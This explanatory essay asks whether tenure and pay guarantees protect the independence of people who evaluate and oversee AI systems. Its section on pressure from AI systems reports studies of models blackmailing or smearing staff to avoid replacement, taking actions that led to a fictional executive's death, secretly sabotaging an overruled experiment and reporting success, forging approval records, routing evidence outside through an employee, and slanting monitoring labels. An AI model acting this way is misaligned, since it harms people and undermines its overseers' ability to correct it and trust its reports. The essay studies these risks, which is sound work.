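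The agreement's short length may matter more than any of these terms. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore be writing its first report while hoping for a second agreement, which is the position Hamilton thought would compromise a judge. Transluce has publicly committed to disclosing its limits, so being too gentle would do some damage to its reputation. Still, relying on reputation alone seems unwise when a longer agreement would remove much of the temptation to be gentle.

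Apollo's agreement is longer and larger. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the methods developers use to control them. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can only report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

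This rule makes outside evaluators depend on how secure the company's employees are. An employee who points Apollo towards a problem may save it weeks of searching, but after October employees may wonder whether such a conversation is safe. Protecting evaluators without protecting the employees they talk to would therefore achieve less than it seems to.

On 4 December Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The restrictions may leave Apollo unable to tell whether models can act against their users or whether safeguards would detect this. OpenAI may have had good security reasons for them, particularly after the Hugging Face incident. But a developer can keep an evaluator on and still prevent it from reaching a definite finding, much as a Polish court president could leave Juszczyszyn in office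 and choose which cases he heard.

A developer can also offer rewards. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more useful on its own. An offer that large would tempt a small company far more than a job offer might tempt a retiring judge, and a bar on later employment would not necessarily cover an acquisition.

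### Making access compulsory

A law can require AI developers to let evaluators in. Illinois is the first American state to require large developers of advanced AI to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Companies usually choose and pay their own financial auditors. An AI developer that can do the same may look for a friendly auditor, which is partly why Laux proposed rotation. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars, and Andersen approved Enron's accounts until both firms collapsed.

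An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors report more truthfully when they are less dependent on the companies they audit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues studied factories that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors themselves, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

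This is stronger evidence than most of what researchers have about judges, because factories were randomly assigned to get the independent auditors. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from central payment. The rechecking may have mattered as much, and rechecking a smokestack is easier than rechecking a judgment that an AI model is safe. Still, the experiment gives Illinois a good reason to have someone other than the developer choose the auditor and set the fee.

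Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed going further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation he outlined that November would require developers to assess risks and accept outside testing, would place evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A developer could then no longer end the arrangement just because it disliked an evaluator's findings.

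Amodei had earlier compared such evaluators to bank supervisors. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervision works because of three things his earlier plan left out: the bank cannot stop the supervisor's pay, the supervisor has a known series of steps from a question to an order, and the supervisor can act at the last step. A government power to block training would supply the third. It would also give the government more influence over the evaluators, who would need protection from being dismissed for finding too many problems, or too few, in a company the government favoured. A power to act is also useless if nobody dares to use it. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

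### The body proposed in *Who Can Say No?*

Rosenbacke and colleagues want overseers who depend on neither a company nor a government. They propose that each company have a team of supervisors who can halt a short list of actions, such as starting a very large training run or letting AI agents operate outside a test environment. They also propose a small independent body outside the companies. It would ask each developer who can stop its systems, who checks that decision from outside, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it, and would publish its judgment of each answer.

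A reply counts as an answer only if it includes a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested. A developer that has never tested such a power can say so. The body could not fine anyone or block a model. Three of the four people behind the proposal disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they might benefit if companies adopted the proposal.

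| | US federal judge | Member of the proposed body |
|---|---|---|
| Length of service | During good behaviour | Three years |
| Grounds for removal | Serious crimes or misconduct | None listed |
| Who can remove | Two-thirds of the Senate, after impeachment by the House | A majority of the other members |
| Source of pay | Public money | A pool of contributions from AI companies and investors |
| Protection of pay | Congress cannot reduce it | No contributor gives more than 20%; two years' money committed in advance |
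| Power | Binding orders | Publication |

Neither a government nor an AI company could dismiss a member, which improves on most of the arrangements above, but the members could dismiss one another. The body would have five to seven members. If it had five, removing one would require the votes of three of the other four. A group of three could therefore remove one of its two opponents, and would then have more than enough votes to remove the other. On a body of seven, a group of four could likewise remove the other three one by one.

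American judges also discipline their colleagues, but Congress did not let judges' councils remove anyone. The proposal could reduce the danger by making misconduct and incapacity the only grounds for removal and letting an outside panel review the decision. It also leaves open who appoints the members and whether they can serve a second term. If the companies that pay into the pool could influence either decision, the members would lose much of their protection.

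The pool is the best part of the design. With a 20% limit, one angry company can withdraw at most a fifth of the money, and the Gujarat experiment supports paying overseers from a central fund. But the limit requires at least five contributors, since four giving 20% each would supply only 80%. With exactly five, any one could threaten the whole arrangement by leaving, because the other four would each provide 25% of what remains and break the limit. The pool would need perhaps ten or more contributors. There are fewer leading AI companies than that, so it would depend heavily on the pension funds and other investors that the proposal also invites to contribute, many of which own shares in the companies under review.

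The period of guaranteed funding is also too short. Contributors would commit two years of funding before the body published its first judgment, but members would serve for three years. In their third year, members' pay might not be guaranteed even though their posts were, and they could worry about the next round of contributions while judging the contributors. Requiring four years of funding in advance would fix this, although fewer companies might agree to it.

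The supervisors inside the companies would have a harder job, because they could halt work. The pool would pay them too, and they would not report to the chief executive. Rosenbacke and colleagues test such an arrangement by asking "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". Both answers are good as long as the contract lasts. But a company facing a halt that might set it back years could withdraw from the contract, reorganise or move the work to a country the contract does not cover. That would abolish the supervisor's office without dismissing the supervisor, as Congress did to the circuit judges in 1802.

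Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this and regard the contract as a way to gain experience while legislators write a law. They suggest that, in the meantime, insurers, customers and the firms that rent out computing power could refuse to deal with a company that left. That might work for computing power, which every developer needs and only a few firms can supply on the necessary scale. But several of those firms also build AI models or own part of a company that does.

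## Pressure from AI systems themselves

Tenure and salary protection guard an overseer against dismissal and pay cuts, which an AI system normally cannot impose. The system could still influence the overseer in at least five other ways.

| Type of influence | Does protection against dismissal help? | Does protection against pay cuts help? |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Only if the threatened harm is losing the job | Rarely |
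| Offers | Somewhat, because the overseer has a secure job to lose | Slightly, if the pay is good |
| Persuasion | Very little | Very little |
| Selective information | Only by making it safer to ask for more | Only by making it safer to ask for more |
| Influence on the employer | Yes, unless the employer believes false evidence of misconduct | Yes |

### Threats

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether AI models would use blackmail to avoid being replaced. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the researchers placed each model in a fictional company and gave it access to the company's emails. The model could learn from the emails that it was about to be replaced and that the person behind the decision was having an affair. Its only real options were to accept being replaced or attempt blackmail.

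Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a deliberately extreme version of the test, most models took actions that led to an executive's death, such as cancelling an emergency alert.

These rates are a poor guide to how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. The researchers acknowledged that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", whereas a real workplace usually offers other options, such as raising an objection. But the experiments show that a model can produce a threat without being asked to.

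Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test (heise, *Anthropic finds answer*). *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the earlier models' behaviour mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations and did not cover models acting on their own with tools such as email.

They also found that a good score can be misleading. Training an older model on situations very like the test reduced its misbehaviour there, but not on separate checks for other kinds of misbehaviour. Training it to give users thoughtful advice about their own ethical dilemmas worked as well on the test and better on a broader assessment. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal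 representations of being tested. Its perfect score therefore probably depended partly on recognising the test, although 7% is still far below the 2025 rates.

If the threatened manager had a judge's tenure, the company could not dismiss him for an affair, so he would keep his job and salary even if the model carried out its threat. He could still lose his marriage and his reputation, which neither tenure nor salary protection covers, just as neither protects American judges from threats to their families. But tenure would make it easier for him to report the threat, because he would know he could not lose his job over the affair, and a colleague could then take over the decision.

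An AI agent has already attacked a person's reputation. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who reviews changes to the widely used charting software matplotlib, rejected an AI agent's code because the project requires a human who understands each contribution. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's account, recounts how the agent then researched him and published an article accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. He thought it unlikely that a person had told it to do so. The agent's operator later came forward.

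The attack failed, and the agent posted an apology. But Shambaugh thinks a similar attack would work on someone with more to hide. He was a volunteer with no salary to protect, and a guaranteed position would not have removed the article from the internet.

### Offers

The blackmail scenario did not test whether a model would offer its overseer a reward. An AI agent that controlled a bank account could offer money, and one without an account could offer valuable information or help with the overseer's other work.

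The earlier method of calculating the cost of an unwelcome ruling also gives the cost of taking a bribe, if the overseer would lose the job when caught:

chance of being caught × yearly pay lost × years left in office.

An overseer who earns a salary of 200 but could earn only 120 elsewhere would lose 80 a year if removed. If the chance of being caught accepting an offer is 20%, an overseer with ten secure years ahead would have an expected loss of 0.20 × 80 × 10 = 160. An insecure overseer who expects to last only two more years would have an expected loss of 0.20 × 80 × 2 = 32. On money alone, an offer of 100 would tempt the insecure overseer but not the secure one. If the salary doubled to 400, the secure overseer's expected loss would rise to 560.

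This supports Klerman and Mahoney's argument for paying judges well. A guarantee against pay cuts helps only if the pay was already good. The calculation leaves out conscience and criminal punishment, which should deter many people from taking bribes at all. It also assumes that someone might notice the bribe, but an AI's offer to draft the overseer's report, for example, might look like ordinary help.

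### Persuasion

Experiments in 2025 found that AI models can change people's minds moderately, and sometimes more. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with various models. The model most heavily optimised for persuasion moved people's views by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among those who initially disagreed. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

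In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had participants answer quiz questions while either an AI model or a paid human persuader tried to steer their answers. When the aim was a wrong answer, the model reduced participants' accuracy by about 15 percentage points and the human persuaders reduced it by about 8.

Both experiments tested members of the public, not trained decision-makers. A safety examiner has more expertise and can often check a claim against other evidence, so a single conversation should have less effect. But an examiner may work with the same model for months, and neither experiment measured the effect of such long contact.

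Secure tenure does little against persuasion, because a person who has changed their mind is not acting out of fear. It may help slightly, because an overseer who could lose their job for blocking a product has a motive to find the arguments for approval convincing.

Secure tenure could also make overseers easier for an AI to persuade, by removing their fear of losing their jobs. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant inside a fictional version of Anthropic and found evidence that the company was misreporting a safety result. It told managers, who told it to drop the matter. When it could not contact outsiders itself, it gave the evidence to a junior researcher called Jenny, told her how a person could get the information out, and helped her word a message to researchers at other companies. Jenny, played by another AI model, had hesitated because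 she might lose her job and be sued.

In this story the model's concern was legitimate, and it warned Jenny of the risks. But her fear of dismissal was one of the main reasons she hesitated. With a judge's tenure she might have agreed sooner, which would have been good if the model was right about the safety result and bad if it was wrong.

### Selective information

An AI system can leave things out when it reports on its own work. Lynch and colleagues simulated an AI company in which a model ran experiments for a research team. The model objected to one experiment, and its managers overruled it. In the clearest case, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly changed the experiment so that it would have no effect, then reported that the experiment had finished successfully and did not mention the change. The model disclosed what it had done only when the project leader asked specific questions, including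 whether the summary left out any changes.

Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in another eight. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly in one of 20 runs. The other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, although most sometimes did so openly. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produce this kind of failure, so the figures are not a fair ranking of the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

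Using a second AI system to check the first may not solve the problem. Lynch and colleagues asked models to read records in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and to label whether it had complied. The correct answer was always no. When the researchers said this answer would be used to train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of cases. When they said instead that the wrong answer would be used this way, the rate fell to 3.3%. The model's labels seemed to depend on their consequences.

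A stricter definition of compliance fixed most of this, and Opus 4.8 then gave the correct label in 92.2% of cases even under the first condition. The records were also about matters that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so the error rate would probably be lower on ordinary material. But an overseer who sees only the labels cannot tell which kind of material was labeled.

The guarantees help here only indirectly. The project leader discovered the change because she asked precise questions before approving the release. An overseer who can't be dismissed for holding up a release is freer to ask more of these questions, but also has to know what to ask.

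### Influence on the employer

An AI system could also try to get its overseer dismissed. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash emailed the whole company about an affair that Kyle Johnson, the fictional technology chief who had decided to shut it down, was having. It called his conduct unprofessional and said it undermined his suitability for the post. According to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says*, the aim was to "severely damage his credibility, reputation, and potentially his job".

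Of the five types of influence, secure tenure protects best against this one. An employer who received such an email could not dismiss an overseer with tenure during good behaviour without proving misconduct. For-cause protection would be weaker, because it usually allows dismissal for inefficiency. An AI system that kept the company's performance records could supply figures, possibly accurate ones, on how slowly an overseer worked or how many of the overseer's warnings had proved false.

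False evidence is a more serious problem. In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Gemini made security changes without permission, falsely recorded that a colleague had approved them, and tried to create a paper trail to support the claim. A similar record could make an honest overseer look guilty of misconduct. The chance to reply that *Trump v. Cook* requires would help only if the overseer could get records that the AI system could not have altered.

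An AI system could also hurt an overseer's chances of getting another job. Shambaugh wondered whether a company considering him for a job might ask a chatbot about him and get a summary of the agent's article. Secure tenure would reduce this worry only for an overseer who did not expect to need another job.

### Automation bias

An overseer can make mistakes even when an AI system exerts no pressure. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output, often instead of looking for other evidence. It is most likely when a system usually works well, because checking it seems a waste of time.

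A 2023 crossover study measured automation bias in 40 clinicians, who diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans both with and without AI help. Bauer reports in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help.

That figure is a share of the clinicians' errors, not of all their diagnoses, so it can be high even when AI help leaves patients better off overall. For example, if AI help reduced errors from 20 to 11, and automation bias caused five of those 11, the share would be 45.5%. But the clinicians might have diagnosed those five patients correctly without AI.

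*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that checks how EU institutions use personal data, describes similar results. Twenty-seven radiologists examined 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. Experienced radiologists were also susceptible. In another experiment, 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants for imaginary patients made worse choices when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation, so explaining a system's output can make people trust it too much.

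In 95% of cases, Spanish police followed the recommendations of a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Officers who checked every case carefully would also often agree with an accurate tool, so this is weaker evidence of over-reliance than the medical experiments, where the researchers knew which recommendations were wrong. Fear of dismissal is unlikely to explain the doctors' errors, so secure tenure would probably not have prevented them.

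### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person can oversee an AI system effectively only if they have enough power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

| Condition | What it requires | What tenure and protected pay add |
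|---|---|---|
| Power to act | A way to stop the system, override it or limit its effects | Nothing directly |
| Access to knowledge | Knowing that there is a risk and what would reduce it | Almost nothing |
| Self-control | Being able to choose an action and carry it out, which requires attention and rest | A little, if job worries are distracting |
| Fitting intentions | Wanting to reduce risks, with due regard to other people's interests | Most of their effect |

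Sterz and colleagues distinguish options that would make no difference, such as pressing a broken stop button, from real options that are merely unattractive. Pressing a working stop button is a real option even if the overseer could be fired for it. The threat of dismissal therefore leaves the overseer's power to act intact but affects their intentions, by giving them a reason not to press the button. Tenure and salary guarantees help by weakening that reason.

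Tenure and salary protection remove one bad reason for overseers to approve a system, which is the fear of losing their job or pay. This is useful only if they also have the power and knowledge to decide otherwise. An overseer with a secure job may still be lazy, share the company's enthusiasm for the product, or also be responsible for its sales.

In 2020 England's exams regulator used an algorithm to adjust school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the algorithm was applied, so life tenure for its members would have made no difference to the students. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that such arrangements can create an illusion of human control, because people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to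 do it.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals mainly with the first two conditions. Article 14 requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Depending on the circumstances, the people assigned to this work must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
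- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely.

This list of abilities does not include job security. Sterz and colleagues find little in the Act that corresponds to fitting intentions, although its penalties give companies a reason to obey it. Article 26(2) requires the organisation using a system to give its overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A manager who forbade staff to override the system would probably breach this rule, but it would be harder to catch one who allowed overrides and then did not renew the contracts of people who used them often.

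In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out a further weakness in the rule on automation bias. It applies to the company that provides the system, while some of the causes lie in the organisation that uses it. A hospital that allowed doctors two minutes per scan could encourage them to rely too much on even a well-designed system. Laux and Ruschemeier also note that automation bias's effect on a decision would be difficult to prove in court, because for many decisions nobody knows what the unbiased answer would have been.

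These duties do not apply yet. According to Bauer, the 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit, education and the courts from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law will apply from 2 August 2028. Even then, Article 14 will cover people who oversee particular systems in use, but it will not protect a researcher who tests a new model inside an AI company, or the staff of the national authorities under Article 70.

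### Doubting a profitable system

The strongest case for tenure and pay guarantees here is that overriding an AI system often means going against the employer's wishes. An employer that has paid for a system, or hopes to sell it, usually wants the overseer to trust it. The EDPS argues that people have real control only if they can override a system without fearing consequences from their organisation, and it regards stable contracts and fair wages as a basis for good oversight.

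Public employment offices in Poland used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to decide how much help each jobseeker should get. Advisers had the authority to change its decisions, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia, staff were supposed to check the debt notices that an automated system called Robodebt sent to welfare recipients. Many approved the notices without proper review, partly because management set targets for how many to issue. In both cases, staff would have found it easier to stop and check if they could not have been punished for slow or inconvenient work.

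The European Commission's research service ran experiments in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI system. The professionals tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests. Some may have done so out of habit or loyalty rather than fear, and secure tenure would not change those motives.

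The guarantees matter most when caution is justified but will usually look like a mistake. Suppose a new system has a 10% chance of a serious fault that would cause 100 million in damage, and a month's delay to look for the fault would cost the company 2 million. If the extra month would reliably find any fault, it prevents an expected loss of 0.10 × 100 million = 10 million, so the delay is worthwhile. But nine times out of ten the overseer will find nothing, and the company will have lost 2 million for no visible benefit. An overseer who could be dismissed after two or three such delays would soon stop asking for them, but secure tenure would let the overseer continue.

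Now suppose the AI system's own report leaves out a warning sign, and the overseer concludes that the chance of a fault is only 1%. The expected loss appears to be 1 million, less than the cost of the delay. A conscientious overseer would then approve the system with or without a guaranteed job and salary, because the guarantees let overseers act on their doubts and this overseer has no doubts to act on.

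Long tenure may even add to the danger, since years of working with a reliable system can make people careless. Airport security partly remedies this with software that occasionally adds a fake weapon to an X-ray image and then tells screeners whether they spotted it. Planted faults could give AI overseers similar practice, as well as test their competence, as long as the system under review did not choose the faults. Overseers can also record their own judgment before seeing the system's, as some radiologists do. Both methods give overseers reasons to doubt a system, and a secure job makes it easier to act on those doubts.
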